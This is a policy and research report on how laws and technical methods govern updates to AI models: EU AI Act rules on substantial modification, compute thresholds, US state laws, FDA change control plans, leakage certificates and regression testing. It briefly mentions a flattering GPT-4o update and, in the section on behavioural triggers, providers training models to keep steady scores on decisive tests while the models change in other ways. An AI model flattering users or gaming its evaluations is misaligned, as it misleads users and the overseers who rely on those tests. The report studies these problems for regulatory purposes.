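The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for the listed purposes, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published that July, moved that date to December 2, 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on how providers should manage quality had been published by then.

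The law firm Cooley also describes a rule for systems lawfully put on the market before the relevant date. The provider can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, but if it significantly changes the design, the changed system must meet them in full. The rule ties a new review directly to significant change, which gives providers of older systems a reason to leave them alone. A recruitment model released in November 2027 could stay on sale for years while the pool of applicants changed. It is uncertain whether retraining the same design on newer data would count as a significant change.

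The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 96*), and the Commission planned to write them in 2026. It was still preparing them when CERRE published its paper in June. The Commission adopted its transparency guidelines on July 20, according to Mayer Brown (2026), but those on substantial modification seem not to have appeared by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but nothing on substantial modification.

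Guidance is further along for the Cyber Resilience Act, a neighbouring law that sets security rules for digital products and defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act. The Commission published that guidance on July 27, 2026, with 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. In the draft that CERRE examined, the main test was whether a software update brought new or greater risks that the original assessment had not anticipated, for example by opening a new route of attack. CERRE thinks the AI guidelines could borrow this method, along with the lists of significant and minor software changes that EU officials use for medical devices. The thresholds would transfer less well, since bias and human oversight are not security problems.

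The CERRE paper proposes keeping routine updates outside the regime, because providers who fear a new assessment may stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The paper also proposes periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial one, which would create more work for such companies. Suppose a system may lose up to three points of accuracy before its provider must reassess it, and each monthly update lowers accuracy by one point. No update exceeds the limit when compared with the previous month's version, but the fourth does when compared with the version last assessed. Comparing against the assessed version takes little extra work if the provider has kept that version or its test results.

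### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Fine-tuning usually starts from a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o or Qwen, and the Act has separate rules for such models. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not settle who has these duties once another company has modified the model.

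The European Commission (2025) tried to fill the gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

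Developers often do not disclose that number. If the modifier does not know it and cannot estimate it, the limit under the guidelines is one-third of a standard figure. That figure is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, which gives a limit of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models it is 10²³, which gives about 3.3 × 10²².

A common estimate shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below these limits:

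compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Suppose a company fine-tunes this model on 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million English words. That takes about

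6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

One-third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³, which is 500,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning run. If the company repeated the run every five hours, as often as Cursor can retrain Composer, it would take about 285 years to reach the limit, even if the Commission added all the runs together. Reaching the limit in one run would take 5 trillion tokens. If the company did not know how much compute the original took and had to use the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10²², it would need about 700 billion tokens, which is still far more text than almost any company has.

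The European Commission accepts this result and says a modifier will become a provider only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

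Purely internal use is also exempt if the process is not essential to a service for outsiders and does not affect people's rights, and if the model does not carry systemic risk. The bank in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a model on its own correspondence, would probably qualify while its staff used the model to sort letters. It might not qualify if the model began drafting replies that customers relied on.

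The one-third rule does not apply when the original provider trains its own model further. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, both before and after release. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would therefore count in law as work on a single model, though OpenAI would have to keep its documentation up to date. For general-purpose models, then, the guidelines mostly determine who is responsible for a change. Whether a change requires a new risk assessment depends on the provider's continuing duties.

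### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The act took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. An update that the EU guidelines treat as part of the same model's lifecycle can require a new public report in California.

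The law does not define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a report. Each of these developers sets its own threshold, which outsiders can read and criticise. Nobody has to approve the report before release, so the law adopts a weaker form of the view that significant change needs new review. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model falls outside the law unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, so the company with 10 million tokens has no duties under this law either.

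New York's RAISE Act treats modified models much as California's law does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to California's, and it applies from January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and requires new disclosures when a developer releases a substantially modified model. Both laws differ more from the EU's high-risk rules, under which even a small company may have to do a new assessment because of what its system is for.

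### Compute as a measure of change

The amount of compute used to make a change can be a poor guide to its effect. The retailer's third variant, the lower shortlist cut-off, took no training, and neither did the line Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt. Experiments discussed later in this report also found large effects from fine-tuning runs far below any legal threshold.

The same problem arises at a larger scale with Thomson Reuters' model, whose final training run on Qwen3.5-397B cost less than $450,000. The run stayed below the one-third limit if the original training would have cost more than $1.35 million at the same prices, which is very likely for a model of that size. Yet the legal-agent score rose by 15.1 points and the robustness score fell by 6.4. A law firm would want to know about both changes, whichever company counted as the provider.

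A relative limit also lets modifiers of larger models use more compute before the presumption applies. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, a modifier can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is 33 times the amount at which the Commission would normally regard a model trained from scratch as a general-purpose model subject to its own obligations.

A fixed compute limit also allows bigger changes as training methods improve, because a better method can change a model more with the same number of operations.

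A modifier that has to estimate the original model's compute can also get it wrong. If its estimate is double the true figure, it will set its one-third limit twice as high as it should, and may wrongly conclude that it has no duties.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that compute is easy to check. A company can calculate it before training from the size of the model and the dataset, and confirm it afterwards from its bill for computing time. Nobody has to run a benchmark or ask experts to decide what "significant" means. A high threshold also spares the thousands of small firms that adapt models for narrow uses, few of which could manage the paperwork required of a model developer.

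Compute use is harder for outsiders to calculate. Uuk reports that three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of compute. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies should keep records, because small firms can then tell whether the requirement applies to them, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether a fine-tuned model still gives safe advice.

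### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty. They object that the one-third rule applies mainly to fine-tuning and misses many changes to prompts, filters and routing.

A capability trigger requires a full new evaluation. It applies if a model's benchmark results shift by more than a set amount, if its refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or if it gains a dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation. It applies when the model keeps its name but its answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit, for example if it follows a required output format less often. A component trigger requires the provider to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, filter, document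 library, routing policy or similar part, regardless of the change's effect.

The scheme would have caught several of the changes described so far. Anthropic would have had to disclose its new line for Claude Code, even though its first tests showed no loss of quality. GPT-5.3 Instant's weaker safety results could have triggered a full evaluation if the drop was large enough. However, the flattering version of GPT-4o could have passed unless someone had thought to test for flattery.

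Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that once a provider knows which tests decide whether it owes a new evaluation, it can train its models to keep steady scores on those tests while they change in other ways. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the problems their tests reveal. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders run secret ones, but accept that neither would remove the problem.

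Rotating the test questions has its own drawback, because fresh questions add chance variation. Suppose a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests both before and after an update. A tester draws 1,000 new requests for each version, and a difference of one percentage point or more triggers a full evaluation. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. With 10,000 requests for each version, false alarms would almost disappear, but the provider would have to run ten times as many tests at every update.

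Behavioural triggers also lack the main convenience of compute triggers, which is that a company knows how much compute it will use before it trains. A provider can find out whether a capability trigger applies only by testing the changed model, so every update needs at least a short review and some need a long one. Providers with automated tests could manage this. Cursor already runs test suites before each release of Composer, within its five-hour cycle. A small firm with one fine-tuned model and no testing staff would find it much harder.

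Someone would also have to choose the thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. Choosing them requires judging harm as well as statistics, since a one-point fall in refusals matters more for questions about weapons than for questions about gambling. Abraham and Bucknall designed the scheme for models that a provider hosts, where one company controls every change and can disclose it. If thousands of companies download an open model and modify their own copies, no single provider can run the tests or keep the log.

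## The case for approving changes in advance

Supporters of approval in advance want to decide before training whether an update will need a new review. The provider tells the regulator which changes it expects to make and which tests each one must pass, and the regulator examines this list together with the product. Later updates that are on the list and pass their tests can go to users without a new application.

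Advance approval suits routine updates. The hospital model in Western Australia did well with retraining every six months, and a strict rule could require two nearly identical applications a year for that. A plan also sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result, so a company that has spent months on an update cannot lower the standard to fit it. But the approach works only if companies can foresee their changes and each update affects only what the company said it would.

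### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The agency calls them predetermined change control plans. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the 2024 guidance of the same title and recommends the same three parts.

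The first part, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes and the performance the changed device should reach. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and includes the pass marks for the tests. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests control those risks. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application for the device, and its safety finding must cover every listed change.

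Plans are for changes that would otherwise need a new application. Manufacturers only have to record smaller changes or report them periodically. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under principles the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2023, planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. "Retrain on scans from new hospitals and release if sensitivity does not fall" could qualify, but "improve the model" is too vague. The guidance covers both automatic retraining and updates that engineers make by hand.

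For a change that is not in its plan, a manufacturer must follow the ordinary rule and file a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It will probably also need a new application if a change listed in the plan fails its tests, or if it carries out the change differently from the protocol. If a manufacturer departs from its plan without permission, its device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, which allows the FDA to seize the device or seek an injunction. The manufacturer can still drop a listed change or file a normal application for it.

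The FDA also wants the labelling to tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance. As updates arrive, the manufacturer should describe each change, the data behind it and how well the device now performs. A hospital with this information would know much more about updates to its device than NEDA knew about the changes to Tessa.

Another rule limits gradual drift between products. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A rival therefore cannot claim equivalence to an update that the FDA has never reviewed.

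### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", to help doctors before they turn to invasive tests such as a biopsy. Imvaria applied for authorisation in June 2022 and received it on January 12, 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*.

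The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* found only "a small probable benefit" and a high level of uncertainty. Imvaria had tested the device on 300 past cases, 83 of them with IPF. The device found 41% of the IPF cases (its sensitivity) and left 87% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The cases dated from 2005 to 2018, so results on modern scans might differ. The agency also disagreed with the study's main endpoints, which compared sensitivity with that of a cautious expert panel and specificity with a fixed figure of 80%. Both comparisons favoured the device. The FDA required a further study on modern scans once the device was released.

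Imvaria applied on June 30, 2025 to add a change plan, and the FDA cleared it on November 7, according to the agency's database. The FDA's clearance summary (2025) lists three permitted kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs, as long as the device still uses the scan. Each new version must perform no worse than the previous one, by the statistical standards used in the original clearance. A version for children or for another lung disease would change the device's intended use, so it would need a new application.

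Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include Imvaria's chief executive, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. They write that the plan was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's records show that it came almost two years later. Version 2 adds a second neural network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity along with the scan. If any of these is missing, the system falls back on version 1.

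Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 cases as before. Version 2 found three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms, increasing sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The test therefore supports the claim that version 2 is no worse more strongly than the claim that it is better, but the plan required only that it be no worse.

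How much this protects patients depends on what counts as "no worse". The plan's protocol allowed a margin of ten percentage points, which is generous for a device that finds 41% of cases. A version that found 32% would be within the margin while finding about a fifth fewer IPF patients. Version 2 passed easily, since the data made a fall of more than about one point unlikely. Small losses could add up if Imvaria compared each version only with the one before, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested version 2 against fixed minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The FDA's public summary does not give the ten-point margin, so hospitals could not have used it to learn how much sensitivity an update might lose.

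A plan can also let later evaluations repeat the weaknesses of the first. Imvaria tested version 2 on the old scans that had worried the FDA. If it tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on them too, it will gradually learn which designs suit those 300 patients, even if it never trains on their scans. With only 83 IPF cases, one patient's result changes measured sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points. New cases would fix this, and the follow-up study that the FDA required could supply them.

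### How many manufacturers have a plan

Few manufacturers have taken up the option. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. An earlier count by Carvalho (2025) found 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024. If the two counts used similar definitions, about 28 of the 43 plans date from 2025, so use is low but growing.

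Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One may be that many manufacturers do not update their models at all. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI, notes that devices generally stay locked after authorisation. Another may be the time it takes to get a plan cleared. The FDA took just over four months to clear Fibresolve's plan. If an ordinary application for version 2 would have taken about as long, the plan will save review time only from the second update onwards.

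Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public can learn about the 43 plans. Public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of them and described the test protocol for 83%. They covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how users would hear of changes and what the effects might be, for 72%. For the other 12 or so devices, the documents lacked at least one element. The study did not examine how the updated devices performed. The Fibresolve paper does, but only for one device and with the manufacturer's involvement. It is still unknown whether patients do better with devices that have plans.

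### Article 43(4) of the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar exemption. Article 43(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system and its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For systems that learn only when engineers retrain them, the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

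*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. The retailer's recruitment model, for example, became less accurate for applicants over 50 after retraining, while its overall accuracy rose. If its provider had declared only that it would retrain the model every year on recent applications, the plan would have covered that update. A requirement that accuracy remain stable in every age group would have ruled it out, but it is unclear whether the Act requires plans to include one.

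Article 43(4) also differs from the FDA's system in who approves the plan. The FDA must approve each plan before the manufacturer can use it. Where the Act lets providers assess their own systems, as in recruitment, nobody outside the company has to agree in advance that the planned changes are safe, although a regulator can inspect the documents later.

The EU's separate law on medical devices does not yet provide for change plans. A proposed reform would add them, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The paper's main reservation is that a plan can include only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and makers of innovative AI often can't predict what they will need to change. Imvaria could foresee in 2025 that it might want to add lung capacity as an input, but nobody could have listed in advance the bug that Anthropic found in August 2025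 while fixing another. Urgent repairs will therefore often fall outside a plan unless it covers returning to an earlier version.

### Whether updates stay within their declared scope

A regulator that approves a bounded change needs evidence that the update stayed within its bounds. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tests whether ordinary updates to language models stay within their bounds.

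In one proposed scheme, the developer declares a region before training, meaning the kinds of input on which it wants to change the model's decisions, such as medical questions. It publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code computed from the text, so that anyone can later check that it has not changed the region to fit the result. After training, the operator runs the old and new models on the same requests. Leakage is how often the two models decide differently on requests outside the region. A certificate is a statistical guarantee that leakage is below a chosen limit. The method must have only a small chance, such as 5%, of certifying an update whose leakage is above that limit.

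A simpler rule would limit the share of all decisions that an update may change. If *m* is the share of requests inside the region, *c* the share of those on which the decision changes, and λ the leakage, then

total change = *m* · *c* + (1 − *m*) · λ

In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, 8.9% of requests were in the region and 23.7% of those decisions changed. Even with no leakage, the update would change about 2.1% of all decisions (0.089 × 0.237), so a regulator that limited total change to 2% would reject it. A 5% limit would allow it, but would also allow an update that changed no decisions in the region and almost 5.5% of those outside it.

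The problem gets worse as the region grows. Suppose an update should change half the decisions in a region that makes up 40% of requests. The intended change alone then affects 20% of all decisions, and a limit of 20% would permit leakage of up to 33%.

Comparing accuracy before and after the update is no substitute either. A medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points. But 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong, so about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another. A law firm using the model would have lost some correct answers to an update meant only for medicine.

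### What a certificate costs

An operator can measure leakage without knowing the right answers, because it only has to see whether two models agree. If it checks *n* requests outside the region and finds no changed decision, Usama and Qadir's method certifies that leakage is below ε, with an error rate of α, as soon as

(*n* + 1) · (1 − ε)^*n* ≤ α

With ε and α both at 5%, the left side is 0.0503 for 157 requests and 0.0481 for 158, so 158 requests are enough. One changed decision would raise the number needed to 210.

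An operator that committed to checking the results only once, after a fixed number of requests, would need just 59. The additional requests are needed so that the operator can check results as they come in and stop when they are good enough. Doing that with an ordinary test often gives false assurance. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir applied an ordinary test after every five requests to updates whose leakage was exactly at a limit of 2%. The test certified 33% of them, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

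These numbers are small enough for a busy service to collect within minutes. The greater difficulty is training an update that can pass.

### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir trained updates on open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and tested them using requests from a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in eleven domains. One update taught a model 2,000 medical exam questions, and another 2,000 legal ones. A third taught it a company policy of filing science and technology news under business. When they trained these updates in the ordinary way, with LoRA adapters, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region.

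The policy update leaked most because its training data always listed science and technology as option D and business as option C. The model learned the intended rule, but it also learned to prefer the letter C. On unrelated questions, more than 80% of its changed answers moved to C. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage on Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%. A regulator reading a plan for this update would have seen a harmless rule about news categories and could hardly have guessed that it would affect answers about chemistry.

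Models that other people had fine-tuned and published showed the same pattern. In ten of them, fine-tuning changed 6% to 14% of decisions but moved accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Adapting one model to Russian changed 14.1% of its decisions on English questions.

Part of any such change is noise. When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model but grouped the requests differently, tiny rounding differences changed up to about 1% of its decisions. Most of the updates changed several times that share. The main exception was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that the larger models could already mostly solve, which changed 2% or less of decisions on the multiple-choice questions.

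A developer could declare a bigger region to reduce leakage, but the plan could become so broad that a regulator would learn very little from it. Usama and Qadir had a model judge how well each question matched the description of the update. These judgements were about as good as guessing at predicting which decisions outside the region would change. A short trial run of the training predicted them much better, but even then the developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all requests to bring leakage down to 5%.

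### Training a model to keep its other answers

Better results came from changing the training. Usama and Qadir added a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + β · KL(old ‖ new)

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's on a sample of ordinary requests, and it is zero when the two agree. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old answers. Usama and Qadir call this anchoring. It requires sample requests in the same format as those the model receives in use, but not correct answers to them. With β = 1, leakage fell as follows.

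| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary LoRA updates qualified for a certificate at 5%. All six anchored pairs did, some with a stronger anchor, after 200 to 1,750 requests. They qualified again on questions held back until the end.

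The usual remedies did worse. For example, penalising changes on the training questions themselves reduced leakage enough only when the penalty was so strong that the model barely learned the new policy.

Anchoring can also reduce the gains from training. On the Qwen model, ordinary training improved medical accuracy by 2.8 points and anchored training by only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring can prevent useful side effects as well, such as corrections outside the region, because the method counts every change there as leakage. In most trials on a third model, Mistral-7B, anchored updates still leaked too much to be certified. When Usama and Qadir adjusted all the weights instead of an adapter, anchoring worked well enough only with very small training steps.

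### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate describes an average, so an update can affect some groups very differently from what the certified figure suggests. One anchored update, which taught Qwen false facts about certain subjects, made unintended changes to 5.3% of answers overall but to about 90% of answers to closely related questions about other subjects. A hospital that cares about patients over 80 would therefore need a separate certificate for them. A certificate also applies only to the kind of traffic the operator sampled. If one kind of request later becomes three times as common, the share of all requests with unintended changes could be as much as three times the certified figure.

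Small leaks also add up. Usama and Qadir prove that the total drift outside all declared regions is at most the sum of the leaks from each update. After four successive updates, ordinary training had changed 19.0% of decisions outside those regions on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with anchoring. But if each update leaks 5%, the limit on total drift reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it no longer guarantees anything. A company that updated once a month would reach that point in less than two years, and one with Cursor's five-hour cycle in about four days. Before then, a regulator would have to ask for a comparison with the version it originally approved, much as CERRE proposes for substantial modification.

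The method fails for open-ended conversation. Usama and Qadir gave models 2,000 ordinary chat prompts and had another model judge whether the substance of each reply had changed. Rerunning an unchanged model with its requests grouped differently altered the substance of 11% to 21% of replies, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long answer can change the rest of it. Ordinary updates altered 40% to 51% of replies, and anchored updates altered 23% to 40%. No update could be certified at 5% or 10%.

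Approval in advance is therefore most credible for systems such as Fibresolve, which gives one of two results that an auditor can count. It is much harder to justify for a chatbot like Tessa, where the harm was in the text of a reply. Even for systems that make simple decisions, Usama and Qadir tested the method only on exam-style questions and with updates of at most a few thousand examples, not on real traffic that changes over months.

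### Provable limits on the weights

A certificate comes after training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to give a guarantee beforehand, so that an update cannot erase earlier skills or safety behaviour whatever data the developer uses. They look for a region *T* of possible weights, around the current ones, in which every setting meets a requirement:

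for every θ in *T*, average of φ(θ, *x*, *y*) ≤ δ

Here φ scores the model's answer to input *x* against the right answer *y*, where lower is better, and δ is the highest average score the developer will accept. If φ counts errors and δ is 0.1, every model in the region is at least 90% accurate on the original task.

In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight a permitted range. Suppose a weight is now 0.40 and may range from 0.37 to 0.45. If fine-tuning would move it to 0.50, the software sets it to 0.45 instead. The developer wants the largest box it can prove safe, because a larger box leaves the model more room to learn. To preserve performance on several earlier tasks, the developer calculates a box for each and keeps the new weights where all the boxes overlap.

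A regulator could write such a box into a change plan and then check an update by comparing the new weights with the permitted ranges, without running the model. Unlike the ranges in Liu and colleagues' *In-Cell Learning*, these boxes limit what the model does.

The guarantee is narrower than "provably safe" suggests. It protects only what φ measures, so a box that preserves accuracy would not prevent flattery. It covers only the original kind of input, but operators often update a model because its inputs have changed. The developer also has to estimate the average from a limited sample, which leaves some chance that the requirement does not hold. The method does not guarantee that the model will learn the new task well. In the worst case, the provable region contains only the current weights, which allows no update.

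Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, on detecting hate speech and on adapting a model to other languages. The method matched or beat common ways of preventing forgetting. Those tasks are far simpler than the work of a general-purpose assistant. Nobody has yet written a φ for such an assistant that covers everything a reviewer would want to preserve.

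## The case for keeping a version fixed until its user has tested the next

A third view is that the organisation responsible for a decision should choose when the model behind it changes. If a bank's assistant misleads a customer about a loan, the customer complains to the bank, so the bank should keep the current version until it has tested the next one on its own work. With control over updates, the charity NEDA could have kept its chatbot Tessa to pre-written answers until it had examined the generative feature.

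A deployer can keep a version fixed in two ways. With a hosted model, it can call a dated snapshot instead of an alias, a practice called pinning. This fixes the weights, although the provider may still change the software around them. The deployer can also download an open model and run it on its own machines, where only its own staff can change it. This gives more control but requires hardware and people to maintain it.

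Many developers don't pin the model version they use. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, scanned 692 open-source projects that use language models and found calls without a pinned version in 55% of them. About 13% of the detections they checked by hand were false alarms, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The researchers recommend sending every call through one piece of code that rejects aliases, which are model names that don't specify a fixed version.

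### Contracts, tests and a gate

Pinning only postpones a change, so the deployer also needs a way to decide when to accept one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a method with three components:

- Production contracts are the deployer's own written rules for how the model must behave in a particular application, with measurable limits.
- A regression suite groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause. The deployer runs each prompt several times, scores each group separately and records the model's name and the time.
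- A compatibility gate compares each group's score with its limit and blocks the update if any group falls short. Staff then review the failure, and may rewrite the prompt or fall back on another model before testing again.

One example is an assistant that writes server software. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all its JSON (a structured format that other programs read) must be valid, and its code must contain no security violations. An update that scored 99% on database code and 98% on JSON would fail the JSON requirement, however good its average. The zero limit on security violations is less strict than it sounds, because a short run of clean results cannot rule out a low rate of violations.

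Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured output often broke. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change at Anthropic, but ordinary randomness could also explain it.

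The trial shows that grouped tests can find breakages. It doesn't show how many breakages 25 prompts would miss, or whether a gate reduces harm in a live product. Chishti and colleagues set their limits by intuition and regard the choice of limits and the coverage of the tests as open problems.

### Regressions behind a better average

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an insurer uses a model to accept or reject claims, and tests the old and new versions on 1,000 past cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or it may have fixed 50 and broken 30, since both give the same average.

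The second possibility could look like this:

| Claims | Cases | Old version right | Fixed | Broken | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage | 100 | 90 | 0 | 25 | 65 |
| All others | 900 | 810 | 50 | 5 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 30 | 920 |

Accuracy has risen by two points overall but fallen by 25 points for people with storm damage. The insurer can discover this by running every version on the same fixed set of cases, called a regression set, and comparing the results case by case.

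A simple first check is the rate of changed outcomes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it as

*D* = share of requests *x* for which *g*(old, *x*) ≠ *g*(new, *x*)

where *g* is the outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. For the insurer, *D* is 80 in 1,000, or 8%, four times the change in accuracy. As with leakage, the insurer can calculate it without knowing the right answers. Staff can then read the 80 changed cases instead of all 1,000 to find the 30 regressions.

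The rate misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. Tessa answered its users both before and after its upgrade, so *D* could have been zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring correctness, and testing each update on fresh cases as well as the fixed set. They have not tried the scheme on a real system.

### From image classifiers to language models

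Researchers have studied this problem for years under the name "backward compatibility". *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, called regressions "negative flips" and measured them as a share of all cases. For the insurer, that share is 3%. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes another early measure, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps. The insurer's new version keeps 870 of 900, or 96.7%.

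Companies that retrain their own models have the same problem. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that training afresh on the old and new data gives a better classifier but causes many negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It proposes blending the weights of the two models to reduce these flips. For language models, *MUSCLE* trains an adapter for the same purpose. These methods are for whoever trains the model, so the customer of a hosted model can only measure the regressions and decide whether to accept them.

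Regressions are harder to measure in a language model, because it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as regressed only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was unlikely to be due to chance. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average on hard mathematics by 7.3 points, but 6% of the questions regressed. In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions regressed, and a gate that checked only the average would have passed all six. A firm with easier work would probably see fewer changes, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed.

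Running each question once did not identify regressions reliably. Only 87 of the 202 regressions showed up in a single run of each model. The new model appeared to regress on another 88 questions, but on 34 of those it was about as good as the old one or better.

Xu and Wu also found a regression that would affect only some customers. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the format had to be exact, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring overlooked small differences in format. This would cause problems for a company whose software reads the answers, but a company whose staff read them might not notice. OpenAI can't run every customer's acceptance test, which is a good reason to let the deployer decide when to switch versions.

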